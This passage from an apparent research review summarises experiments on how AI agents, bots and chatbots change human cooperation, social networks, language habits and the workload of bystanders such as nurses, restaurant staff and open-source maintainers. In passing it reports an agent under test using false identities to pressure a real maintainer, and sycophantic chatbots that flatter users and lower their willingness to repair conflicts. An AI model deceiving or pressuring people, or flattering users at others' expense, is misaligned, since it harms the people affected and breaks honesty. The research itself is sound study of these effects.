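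Questioners solved the most sums when the agent handled the whole call. They solved 33 per cent fewer without help and 36 per cent fewer when they shared the conversation with the agent. Sharing it therefore didn't help them solve more, and 13 of the 18 said it made taking part more of an effort. Most felt they had to keep checking what the agent was saying on their behalf.

The people at the other end gave ratings that did not differ significantly between the three calls, including for how attentive the questioner seemed. Only 3 of the 18 suspected automation. Eighteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference in ratings, but the agent was convincing enough for a short, structured conversation.

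The call was supposed to give the questioner information about a student, but a questioner who let the agent handle the call heard none of the conversation. One partner kept referring to a student as "they" while the agent kept saying "he". A human listener might have noticed the correction. Good ratings from the partner are evidence that the agent kept the conversation going, but not that the two people understood each other.

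Cheng and colleagues did not measure cooperation, and neither person in their study had to give anything up for the other. The social harm from delegation is clearer when money is at stake. In a large online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people in two-player games were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decision, which fits the machine penalty. They were also less trustworthy and coordinated less well.

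### Suggestions for one person or for the pair

Assistants that suggest messages leave more of the decision to the user, who can edit or ignore each suggestion. Their effect on the relationship depends on whose perspective the suggestions take into account. *Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025) tested this with 482 people, pairing each with someone who either shared their views or disagreed with them. The partners chatted and then played a prisoner's dilemma.

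One group of participants received no suggestions. A second received personalised suggestions, which GPT-4 based on each participant's own survey answers. A third received relational suggestions. The researchers used both people's answers to tell GPT-4 whether the pair agreed or disagreed, and GPT-4 adapted the style of the message accordingly. Relational suggestions are meant to change how people say things without changing what they say, according to Shirado's lecture slides, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025).

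Personalised suggestions widened the gap in cooperation between pairs who agreed and pairs who disagreed. With relational suggestions, both kinds of pair cooperated equally. An assistant that helps two people express themselves can therefore make them less able to work together.

Suppose two researchers disagree about buying a second microscope. A personalised assistant would help each argue their own side. A relational assistant might suggest that the researcher who wants it first acknowledge that the money could pay for a technician, then make the same case for buying. To suggest this, the assistant has to know what the colleague thinks. Claggett and colleagues had survey answers from both participants, but an ordinary email assistant would have to guess or use information that the colleague may not want to share.

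*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) extended the comparison to groups. Its 711 participants discussed political topics in small chat rooms and could switch rooms. Personalised suggestions barely changed people's tendency to share a room with others of the same opinion. Relational suggestions reduced that tendency and made conversations more positive. Personalised help did no clear harm here, although it had widened the cooperation gap in pairs.

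Relational suggestions had this effect even though many participants used few or none of them, possibly because people who accept suggestions can write faster, so their messages make up more of the conversation. Huq and colleagues also told people to use the same relational approach without AI help, and detected no effect on who shared a room with whom. People may find such advice hard to follow in the middle of an argument. But the researchers ran that test in May 2026, months after the main experiment, so differences between the two sets of participants could have contributed.

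*Just You, Me, and ChatGPT*, a Princeton student thesis, tested a language model that edited players' messages for tone and clarity before they played economic games. The edits reduced earnings in games that depended on trust, most of all in prisoner's dilemmas with a strong temptation to defect, but had no overall effect in coordination games. A possible explanation is that vague or half-hearted wording helps people recognise a partner who may not keep a promise, and editing removes that clue, which matters less in coordination games. This is minor evidence, but it raises the question of whether any assistant that makes people sound more cooperative than they are could have a similar effect.

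### When people suspect help

The effect of assisted writing also depends on what the reader believes about it. Huq and colleagues describe two earlier studies. Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found that smart replies, the short ready-made answers in messaging apps, changed how people wrote and made them trust their conversation partners more. This was probably because the suggested replies were more emotionally positive. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) found that people may judge a message less favourably when they believe an AI wrote or helped write it.

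The same reply can therefore improve a relationship if the reader doesn't suspect AI involvement and damage it if they do. In the voice study, these suspicions were unreliable. After the researchers revealed the agent, partners tried to identify how each call had been handled. They were right about 10 of the 18 calls that the agent had handled alone, but only 5 of the 18 in which it shared the talking. Guessing would get about 6 right in each group. One partner took a repeated question as a sign of automation, but the questioner had not heard the answer. Others had excused the agent's odd replies during the call because they assumed a person was asking for clarification or wanted to move on.

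This gives people an incentive to hide the help they receive. A researcher who tells a colleague that an assistant improved the tone of her apology may get less credit for the apology than one who keeps quiet. Drivers in the toy-car experiment could not hide their equipment, because each knew what the other had.

### Roads and workplaces

None of these experiments took place in real traffic or an office, so how far their results apply there depends on how similar the situations are. The toy-car drivers faced the same partner ten times in a row and could return a favour within a minute, whereas drivers on a motorway seldom meet again. Signs and traffic law also settle many questions of who goes first on real roads. Shirado and colleagues consider their setting closer to a quiet neighbourhood, where the same people keep meeting at the same narrow places.

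The stakes were also low. A crash cost participants at most $1.50, and the automatic steering was always available to prevent a head-on collision. Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably rely on it less if it sometimes failed. Few drivers would use a real car's emergency steering as their normal way of passing an oncoming vehicle. The experiment is therefore more relevant to systems that routinely decide when to give way than to those that act only in an emergency.

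Both cars in the experiment also had the same assistance, whereas assistance varies between cars on real roads. In the earlier example, suppose only A's car steers automatically, and its swerve is enough to clear the road. B can then go straight every time and score 10. A's best response is also to go straight and let the car swerve, which scores 7. Together they get 17 points per round, more than the 16 from taking turns, but A's car gives way every time. If drivers learned to recognise cars that always yield, the owners of those cars might bear most of the delay. Automated cars that smooth traffic avoid this problem because they help without anyone having to give way.

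Workplaces resemble the experiment more closely in one respect, because colleagues deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two researchers want the microscope on Tuesday morning. Without AI assistance, they talk, one gives way, and the other remembers it the following week. If their booking assistants instead move both of them to less convenient times, the researchers don't have to talk and neither owes the other a favour. Such assistants work like automatic steering, whereas one modelled on automatic braking would hold both bookings and ask the researchers to settle it themselves.

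Automatic rescheduling is better if the less convenient times hardly matter, because it saves the researchers an unnecessary conversation, just as automatic steering saved the drivers time. If those times matter a lot, the researchers would do better by taking turns. They may also need the habit of accommodating each other for problems the assistant can't solve, such as who stays late when an experiment overruns.

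Colleagues can maintain that habit in ways the drivers could not. They meet outside the booking system, can talk at length and have a manager who may step in. The loss of cooperation could therefore be smaller than in the experiment, or easier to reverse. The laboratory could test this by switching off automatic rescheduling for a few weeks and recording whether researchers start giving way to one another again. Five rounds with a toy car are too few to tell how long that would take.

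## When an agent changes who is connected to whom

An assistant that books separate times for two researchers spares them one conversation. Other systems influence whom people deal with at all, as social networks do when they recommend accounts to follow. In a social dilemma, cooperating still costs people money when a bot sets an example by cooperating. A bot can instead change what people earn by cooperating or refusing to, by helping them leave a partner who takes without giving.

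In Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment, cooperating cost a person 5 cents per neighbour in each round and gave each neighbour 10 cents, while defecting cost nothing. Each person had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours, so nobody could withhold help only from defectors.

Two cooperators who share a tie each gain 5 cents a round from it. If one of them starts to defect, he gains 10 cents a round for as long as the other keeps cooperating. If his partner cuts the tie after three rounds, he has made 30 cents, the same as he would have made by cooperating for six. Defecting therefore loses him money if more than six rounds were left when he started. The cut also saves the cooperator 5 cents a round.

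### Bots that help people leave

The experiment had 1,024 participants in 64 groups of 16, with eight groups in each condition. In every group, the software picked 5 per cent of the human pairs at random each round. One person in each pair saw what the other had just done and could then break their tie, or form one if none existed, without the other's consent.

In some conditions, each person's bot offered one more choice of this kind, so the share of pairs that could change rose to 16 per cent. These bots always cooperated, and people could ignore their offers. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

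| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a tie with someone chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To break a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent was statistically significant (p = 0.020), but it somewhat overstates the effect, because those groups happened to start below the average of 68.2 per cent and part of the rise may be a recovery from that low start. The random offers are the fairest comparison, because the groups that received them had the same number of extra chances to change ties. Aiming those chances at defectors made a difference of about 11 points by the end.

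The bots' offers to connect people with cooperators failed because everyone received them, including defectors, who gained new people to exploit. Shirado and Christakis estimated that people cooperated less when they had more neighbours and more when a larger share of those neighbours cooperated. Suppose someone has five neighbours, three of whom cooperate. Dropping one defector raises the share of cooperators from 60 to 75 per cent and cuts the cost of cooperating from 25 to 20 cents.

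Each bot needed only local knowledge to do this. It was connected to only one person and acted on what that person's other neighbours had done in the last round. The bots did not pool information or enforce anything.

Bots that played tit-for-tat gave people much less reason to cooperate. Such a bot rewarded cooperation with 10 cents in the next round, but the average person had about 5.4 neighbours including the bot, so cooperating cost 27 cents a round. The reward covered little more than a third of that, and the bot could not change the person's other ties.

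Breaking ties left the groups with fewer connections at first, but the number recovered to the level of the groups without bots as cooperators found one another. Cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors, which happened in none of the other conditions.

In the last eight groups, a single bot with five ties also increased cooperation significantly compared with having no bot. It cut its ties to defectors and formed ties with cooperators. It then offered to let those cooperators drop any defecting neighbours, and introduced them to more cooperators once they had no defecting neighbours left. By the later rounds, most of its offers were introductions. Introductions had failed as the only strategy, but this bot made them only for people who were already cooperating. Unlike the other bots, it also needed information about who was cooperating elsewhere in the group.

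### A planner that kept defectors connected

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used the same payoffs with groups of 16 over 15 rounds. A single planner saw the whole network and recommended ties to make or break, and players could accept or refuse. The planner was a neural network that learned by trial and error on simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had modelled on that of real participants. Groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5 per cent and ended as follows:

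| Planner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| None (fixed ties) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule separating defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 77.7% |

The learned planner almost always recommended ties between two cooperators and recommended breaking any tie between two defectors. Its advice on mixed pairs, with one cooperator and one defector, changed over time. In each of the first four rounds, it sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations to connect with a cooperator, compared with 0.9 in each of the last four. It also became more likely to recommend breaking mixed ties.

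This produced a well-connected core made up almost entirely of cooperators. Defectors mostly ended up at the edge, with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators, so lower earnings cannot explain why people stopped defecting. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform played a part. The lower cost of cooperating at the edge may also have encouraged defectors to switch, because cooperating with two neighbours costs 10 cents a round, compared with 50 cents for ten.

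The researchers then expressed the learned policy as a simple rule based on players' last choices and the round number. For example, the chance that it recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8 per cent in the first round to 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, this rule increased cooperation about as much as the neural network had. Cooperation fell under a planner that created a similar number of ties but ignored players' behaviour, and it fell faster under one that created as many ties as possible.

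So groups can reach high cooperation without shutting defectors out, although the planner limited their ties and grew stricter. It is less clear why separation did so much better in the 2020 study, where cooperation reached 79.4 per cent. Its games were twice as long, and every person had a bot that gave them money each round. Comparing strategies within McKee's experiment is more reliable than comparing the two studies, and conciliation did better in that experiment.

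### Bots that give nothing or take away

An agent can change who deals with whom even when their ties stay the same. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) arranged five players in a line. In each of ten rounds, players had 30 units that they could give to their neighbours but not keep, and their pay depended on what they received.

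Suppose each player wants one partner to exchange everything with. The middle player approaches one of the two inner players, who is equally likely to accept or to prefer the player at the end of the line. If refused, the middle player tries the other inner player, so the chance of finding a partner is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. The inner players always find a partner, and each end player has a 62.5 per cent chance. Without the middle player, the other four all pair up.

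A bot that gave nothing had much the same effect when it took the middle position. People stopped giving to it and exchanged more with each other. Their average satisfaction was 1.10 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.59 in the same four positions in all-human groups. Satisfaction rose sharply at the ends of the line and fell among the inner players, who lost some bargaining power. Average earnings did not fall significantly.

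When the same bot held an inner position, it deprived an end player of their only possible partner, and average satisfaction fell from 0.35 to −0.16. Both results were only just significant (one-sided p-values of 0.044 and 0.049), although the researchers had registered the predictions in advance. The comparison leaves out the middle player in the human groups, so it doesn't count any loss to a person the bot replaces.

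Bots can also influence a game without playing it. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a grid where everyone had eight neighbours. Bots occupied some places and raised or lowered each neighbouring player's score by a fixed number of points, whether or not that player had cooperated.

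If everyone can meet everyone, this kind of penalty lowers cooperators' and defectors' scores equally, so defectors stay ahead. On the grid, cooperators survive in clusters, and most of the bots end up beside defectors. The penalty then lowers defectors' scores more, and players who copy successful neighbours switch to cooperating. Bots that gave large rewards had the opposite effect because most of the rewards went to defectors.

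The penalties also have a cost. In this game, each cooperator adds one point to the total per human neighbour, so with no bots the average score is eight times the share who cooperate. In the milder of the two dilemmas that He and colleagues studied, 58 per cent cooperated without bots, which gives an average of 4.6. Suppose that bots deducting one point from each neighbour lead everyone to cooperate:

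| Share of bots | Points from human neighbours | Points lost to bots | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

A few bots leave people better off, but with 30 per cent bots, people score less than they would with none, even though everyone cooperates. Part of the loss is the penalty itself. The rest comes from bots taking places where people could have earned points from one another.

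Real people might also retaliate, or react in other ways that the simulated players could not. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* describes experiments in which bots gained less trust than humans did, whether they helped others or punished those who refused to help.

### How one person gets left out

The average level of cooperation can hide what happens to individuals. Suppose five researchers can help the colleagues they work with each day. Helping takes 5 minutes per colleague and saves that colleague 10 minutes. A, B and C all work with one another and help everyone they work with. D works with B and C, E works with A and B, and neither D nor E helps anyone.

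An assistant then asks each helper whether to stop working with an unhelpful colleague. A and B drop E. C drops D, but B keeps D, who starts helping to avoid losing B too.

| Net minutes saved per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 5 |
| E | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | **40** |

The share who help has risen from 60 to 80 per cent, and all three original helpers are better off. But the group as a whole saves less time than before, and E now works with nobody, so she can't help anyone. Under the rules of the 2020 experiment, a person without neighbours made no choice in that round, so an analyst could leave E out and report that everyone cooperates.

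If the assistant had advised A to keep working with E, the share who help would still be 80 per cent and the total would be 45 minutes. E could then raise the total to 50 minutes by starting to help. This is closer to what the learned planner did.

In the main 2020 experiment, nobody could become as isolated as E, because each person kept a tie to a cooperative bot. The random draws also gave people who had lost ties a chance to form new ones. A workplace system might have neither safeguard.

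### Tests with language-model agents

Recent experiments with language models mostly let the agents choose their own partners, and do not test how people respond to an agent's suggestions. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had eight agents play 16 rounds with the same costs and benefits as the 2020 experiment. The agents, which ran on small, freely available models, could add or drop ties. Groups running Mistral always cooperated and tended to gain ties, while groups running Gemma3 cooperated less and lost them.

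In groups that mixed four models, cooperation was highest (76 per cent) in random networks. Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure, but these networks also started with an average of only 2.5 ties per agent, compared with 6.25 in the network type with the least cooperation (66 per cent), so cooperating cost less. The study had no condition with fixed ties, so it cannot show whether being able to change ties helped. Agents also cooperated more when told to maximise their own wealth (89 per cent) than when given neutral instructions (65 per cent), which is odd because defecting saves money in this game.

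*Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) tested which partners agents choose among candidates with equal abilities but different described personalities. People often prefer partners like themselves, but agents described as conscientious mostly chose vigilant or open agents over other conscientious ones. If organisations let agents assemble teams, preferences like these will determine who works together before anyone can observe how well the teams perform.

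Exclusion may not be necessary for cooperation. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), contributions in groups of simulated people rose over time when members could gossip about one another, and letting them also expel members made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about humans because, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found, language-model agents can reproduce a human group's overall cooperation without behaving like its individual members. Simulations of this kind are therefore a poor guide to how someone like E would react.

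### Governing people who have not agreed

An agent that manages ties has a kind of authority. Its designers decide what counts as defection, and the people who lose ties may not have agreed to that standard or even know it exists. The bots in the 2020 experiment judged people by how they acted in a single round. In a research lab, the same rule could cut off someone who had been ill for a week. Shirado and Christakis did not test how accurate the bots' information has to be. They also warn that tightly knit clusters could encourage groupthink. Language models could extend this authority. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) describes a system in which a language model observes a whole population and designs interventions to influence chosen members.

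One reply is that the agents can be open about what they do. When Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, the offers to break ties with defectors still increased cooperation. Labelling the bots in the sharing experiment made no significant difference. These effects therefore do not seem to depend on secrecy, unlike those of the bots that lost their advantage once people recognised them. But disclosure may have other drawbacks. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports that people helped less when they knew that their network included bots, largely because they thought bots less deserving of help. People also cannot tell from a label that identifies a bot what standard the bot applies.

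A second reply is that people can refuse, but refusing protects only the person who receives the suggestion. Participants in both tie-changing experiments could decline any suggestion, and McKee and colleagues propose that people should also be able to opt out of dealing with the agent altogether. In the example, A and B could each have refused to drop E, but E had no say. Even after opting out, E could lose every colleague through suggestions made to others. Individual consent is therefore not enough, and the group needs a way to decide whether to use such an agent and what rules it should follow. McKee and colleagues call for participatory and democratic methods, and for communities to be able to steer or resist these systems.

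Limits on exclusion would protect E more directly. A laboratory could forbid its assistant to recommend cutting anyone's last tie, require evidence from more than one day, and have it regularly suggest ways for people who have lost ties to reconnect. The learned planner did better than the rule that separated defectors, which suggests that such limits need not reduce cooperation. However, nobody has tested these particular limits, and they would not suit every case. Harassing colleagues is more serious than failing to return favours, and a rule that preserved a harasser's last tie would leave one person to bear the harassment.

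## How effects reach people who do not use the system

In the example of the five researchers, E lost her colleagues because of advice an assistant gave to them, not to her. A spillover is an effect like this on people who do not themselves use or deal with an AI system. An assistant can also affect outsiders through the habits its users pick up from it, what it learns about the people those users deal with, and the requests it sends to those people.

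### Habits carried into human company

The robot that made its teammates more willing to admit mistakes and laugh together also got them to talk more. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) placed 153 people in 51 groups of three, each with a humanoid robot. The groups built railway routes on tablets for 30 rounds, and a round succeeded only if all four players finished their track. The software made every player, including the robot, fail twice.

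After each round, one version of the robot made a vulnerable remark by admitting a mistake, telling a story about itself or making a joke. A second version stated a neutral fact, such as the number of rounds completed, and a third stayed silent.

| Robot's remarks | Average talking time per person | Inequality of talking time (0 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 254 s | 0.14 |
| Neutral | 124 s | 0.14 |
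| None | 120 s | 0.25 |

People talked about twice as much with the vulnerable robot, and about 88 per cent of what they said to a particular teammate was addressed to another person rather than the robot. They also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not more supportive. People shared talking time equally evenly with either of the robots that spoke, so the vulnerable remarks do not explain the difference in how evenly they shared it.

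The experiment can't isolate the effect of admitting mistakes, because the same robot also told jokes and stories. Every participant also dealt with the robot directly, and the researchers recorded conversations only while it was there. The study is good evidence that a machine's manner can change how the people around it treat each other, but it doesn't show whether they talked differently afterward, when the robot was gone.

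A robot's support can also displace the support people give one another. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* reports an experiment in which a robot encouraged the outsider in a team of three people. The outsider contributed more, but the other two gave the outsider fewer signs of listening, such as "mm-hm".

Effects on vocabulary are easier to trace beyond a system's users. Language models overuse certain words, including "delve" and "meticulous". In writing, these words may come from pasted model text, so researchers look for them in unscripted speech to see whether people have adopted them. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 1,326 episodes of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. Twenty words that language models overuse became about 23 per cent more frequent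 on average, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed.

Only five of the 20 words rose significantly in use, and two, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly. One of the five, "align", may have spread because people now talk more about aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause, since nobody can observe how people would have talked without language models.

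In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate ChatGPT's effect on the words people use in speech. The enlarged 2026 version covers 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word they studied, the researchers found a combination of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. They used the combination's later trend as an estimate of how the word's use would have changed without ChatGPT.

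In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was used about 44 per cent more often than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 per cent. Use of 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most rose. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with invented release dates well before the real one, which makes ChatGPT a more likely cause than a trend already under way. Use of "delve" later fell below the estimate. By then many people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had also begun to use it less.

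An experiment by the same team shows how people may pick up these words. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

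People therefore pick up words from chatbots and use them when speaking to others. The evidence does not show those words passing from a user to a listener who never uses a chatbot. Podcast speakers may well use chatbots themselves, and Yakura and colleagues only simulated the spread to people with no direct contact. Passing on words is also a minor effect. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that adopting an AI's vocabulary differs from letting it make one's decisions.

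In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) make the much broader claim that habits formed with chatbots spread from person to person. For example, someone used to instant replies, constant availability and agreement might have less patience with a friend who is busy or disagrees, according to the summary in Kent and Medway Mental Health NHS Trust's *AI as companion and adviser* (2026).

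The piece, a short Correspondence in a journal, proposes this but does not measure it. It draws on existing work and calls for studies that follow people and their networks over time. Northeastern University's *AI-human relationships are real and come with real consequences, researchers find* presents it as a set of findings, but also reports that Teixeira describes it as a call to action.

Experiments with sycophantic chatbots, which flatter their users and agree with them, test the beginning of this chain. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people became less willing to repair a conflict after consulting such a chatbot. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

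*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who used a neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. Among people who used a sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 0.13 points. But in a separate test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These results describe what users felt and intended, so researchers would have to ask users' friends to find out whether those friends received fewer apologies.

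### People drawn in by someone else's assistant

Suppose a researcher in the laboratory lets her assistant read her messages so that it can remind her what her colleagues have told her. The assistant now has what they wrote, though none of them agreed to this. They are secondary users, people affected by someone else's use of an AI that they do not control and may not know about.

In *Futuring Social Assemblages*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) explored what such people might object to. All 24 participants were graduate students on one online computer science programme. Twelve first discussed how AI might help people make connections online. The researchers then drew 15 storyboards of imaginary products, covering five stages of a relationship and three levels of AI ability. Finally, they showed the storyboards to 18 students, including six of the original twelve, in interviews lasting one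 to two hours.

Six of the 18 participants did not want an AI to collect or analyse their side of a conversation for somebody else's benefit. One imagined being out with friends and wondering whether they were "having AI analyze me right now". That worry could spoil an evening even if no one's assistant was listening. Yet some participants also liked the idea of an assistant that remembered personal details, because people enjoy being asked about their children by name. A colleague may enjoy such a question but be disturbed to learn that it came from an assistant's record.

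Participants also expected to doubt the messages they received. An AI might have written an apology to end an awkward conversation, and some said they would be less likely to answer a message if they realised an AI had written it. Others foresaw pressure to use such tools themselves. One expected to use them because most people would and she didn't want to miss out socially. Another pointed out that an agent posting ten times a day would give him more work, because he would have to keep track of what it had said in his name.

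Participants disagreed about the remedy. One wanted everyone to be able to see when somebody was using an AI, while another wanted to consult it privately to avoid embarrassment. A rule that made AI use visible to protect secondary users would therefore take away users' privacy.

Interviews like these are useful for discovering objections that a designer has missed, and the reasons behind them. They can't show how common the objections are, because the participants all had technical backgrounds and wanted more online contact. They also can't show what people would do. The storyboards were sometimes deliberately provocative, which may have suggested worries that participants would not otherwise have had.

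Reactions to a working system can be quite different from imagined ones. In the voice-call experiment, most of the people at the other end never suspected automation. Imagined discomfort is therefore a poor predictor of complaints, but the students' concern may still be valid, since people who never notice the agent have no chance to refuse it.

### Requests to bystanders

Agents often need facts that aren't stored on any computer, and the easiest way to get them is to ask a person. *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, an essay by Bhatt in the magazine Noema, describes several such requests. A diagnostic agent asks a junior doctor to check whether a patient's legs are swollen. A scheduling agent asks a senior nurse whether a consultant could take another complex case. An agent that monitors climate risks asks someone who lives near a bridge to photograph the water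 level.

These scenarios are hypothetical, but the essay mentions one reported event in which a user's agent phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about their ingredients. If each call took two minutes, 80 calls would have used 160 minutes of the restaurants' time. Someone making the calls herself would have had to spend the same 160 minutes, and would probably have stopped after a few calls. The agent removed the effort that used to limit such requests, as the booking assistants did with the microscope.

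Small requests can add up, as in a hypothetical hospital ward with 30 patients and six nurses on a 12-hour shift. Each patient's agent asks a nurse four questions per shift, and each answer takes three minutes, including the walk to the bed. One agent takes up only 12 minutes of nursing time per shift, but all 30 take up 30 × 4 × 3 = 360 minutes, or six hours.

The burden also depends on whom the agents ask. Bhatt warns that an agent with access to someone's messages could work out who replies fastest and who usually says yes. Suppose the agents learn to send half their questions to the quickest nurse and divide the rest among the other five:

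| Time spent on agents' questions per shift | Questions shared evenly | Half go to the quickest nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest nurse | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Each of the other five | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |

The quickest nurse now loses a quarter of her shift and is interrupted every 12 minutes on average. Five of the six nurses are better off than under an even split, so the nurses might well vote for the arrangement.

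Bhatt proposes logging every request agents send to a person and capping how many each agent can send per hour. A cap of one request an hour would do nothing on this ward, because each agent sends only one every three hours. To protect the nurses, the hospital would have to limit how many requests each nurse receives from all agents combined.

Agents working for different people can duplicate each other's requests. Suppose agents working for insurers, delivery firms, the council and several neighbours all want to know how high the river is at the bridge. If 12 of them each ask the same resident for a photograph and each trip takes five minutes, she spends an hour in danger beside a rising river to get information for other people. One photograph, shared among the agents, would have been enough.

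Too many requests can also make the answers worse. Bhatt gives the example of a content moderator who receives so many posts to check that she starts approving them by default. If the quickest nurse did the same, the agents would record that a patient's legs were normal when nobody had looked, and any harm would fall on the patient.

Services such as RentAHuman let agents book people for tasks in the physical world. People who take these jobs know they have done so and expect payment, whereas a restaurant employee who answers an agent's call has made no such agreement. The booking services raise different problems, such as low pay and unsafe work.

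### Volunteer communities

Communities that rely on volunteers are especially exposed because they invite contributions from strangers and have no paid staff to check them. In open-source software, for example, anyone can propose a change to a program, and maintainers, many of them unpaid, review it. An agent can write a plausible change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it.

Suppose a project's maintainers have ten hours a week to review proposals and each proposal takes half an hour, so they can review 20. If people send 16 a week, the maintainers can read them all. If agents add another 24, the maintainers can read only half of the 40. Unless they can tell which proposals came from agents without reading them, about eight of the 16 human proposals go unread. The agents' owners have then affected other contributors as well as the maintainers, and some of those contributors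 may give up.

The burden can come from more than the number of proposals. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a real maintainer. The covert experiment on r/changemyview left the subreddit's volunteer moderators to deal with the consequences.

Maintainers can protect a project by turning away newcomers or asking them to prove themselves first. This saves the maintainers time, but it also keeps out honest beginners, who neither use agents nor caused the problem.

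### What satisfaction scores leave out

Developers commonly ask users how satisfied they are with an answer or a task, but these ratings can't capture harm to people who aren't asked. The customer whose agent phoned 80 restaurants may be delighted with the list of ingredients, while the staff who answered the calls can't rate the agent.

Surveying non-users as well as users helps only if the non-users know what happened. A colleague can't complain about an assistant that has been reading her messages if she has never heard of it. For such harms, a record of what the agent collected and whom it contacted would be more informative than a survey.

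With habits, a satisfaction score can be misleading. The people who became less willing to repair a conflict also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. In another test, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. A developer who kept whichever version users preferred would therefore tend to select the one that was worse for the other person in the conflict.

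Wang and colleagues trace this to design that treats the user's immediate experience as the goal. They suggest adding friction, such as a chatbot that responds to a complaint about a friend by asking a question. They also warn that designers who add friction may become paternalistic, and that these designers need users' informed consent.

### Benefits for people who do not use the system

People who do not use a system can also benefit from it. The controlled car on the ring road helped other drivers, and the bots in the colour game helped people who had no tie to them. Both effects come from controlled experiments, so the evidence that outsiders can benefit is at least as good as this section's evidence that they are harmed.

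Benefits can reach people who do not use the system in the same ways that burdens do. Teixeira told Northeastern University that AI can help non-native English speakers. If their messages become clearer, their colleagues spend less time working out what they mean. By the participants' own account, even the vulnerable robot's effect was welcome.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. They argue that researchers should always ask what the alternative would have been, and for whom the result is better or worse. On the hospital ward, the agents might also answer questions that relatives would otherwise ask a nurse. If each agent spared the nurses four three-minute questions a shift, it would save them as much time as it took. The quickest nurse could still lose time overall, because the agents might mostly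 save time for her colleagues.

A photograph that takes one resident five minutes at the bridge could bring an earlier flood warning to everyone downstream, including people who have never used an agent. Asking her for it may well be worthwhile, and is easier to justify if she has agreed to it beforehand, can take it from a safe place, and has to do so only once.

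## How to analyse a situation before a system is deployed

Before installing any agents, a hospital could estimate how much of its quickest nurse's time they would take. The estimate requires only the number of agents, the number of questions and a guess about whom the agents will ask. Safety engineers have methods for finding less obvious effects, which takes more work. A research team can start by deciding what counts as part of the system, then list what could go wrong and trace how it would happen. It can repeat the analysis with the agents' position, number and visibility changed, then decide what evidence would test each concern before running a trial.

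The same invented ward can serve as the example. It needs 28 nurses, each working three 12-hour shifts a week, to keep six on every shift. The nurses can swap shifts, and each now has a personal agent that arranges her swaps.

### Drawing the boundary

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that an assessment should always cover more than the model. They divide a working agent into a model, a harness, an environment and a delegator. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The delegator is the person or institution that gives the agent its goal and the authority to act. On the ward, the harness is the swapping app, the environment includes the hospital's rota software and staffing rules, and each nurse is the delegator for her own agent.

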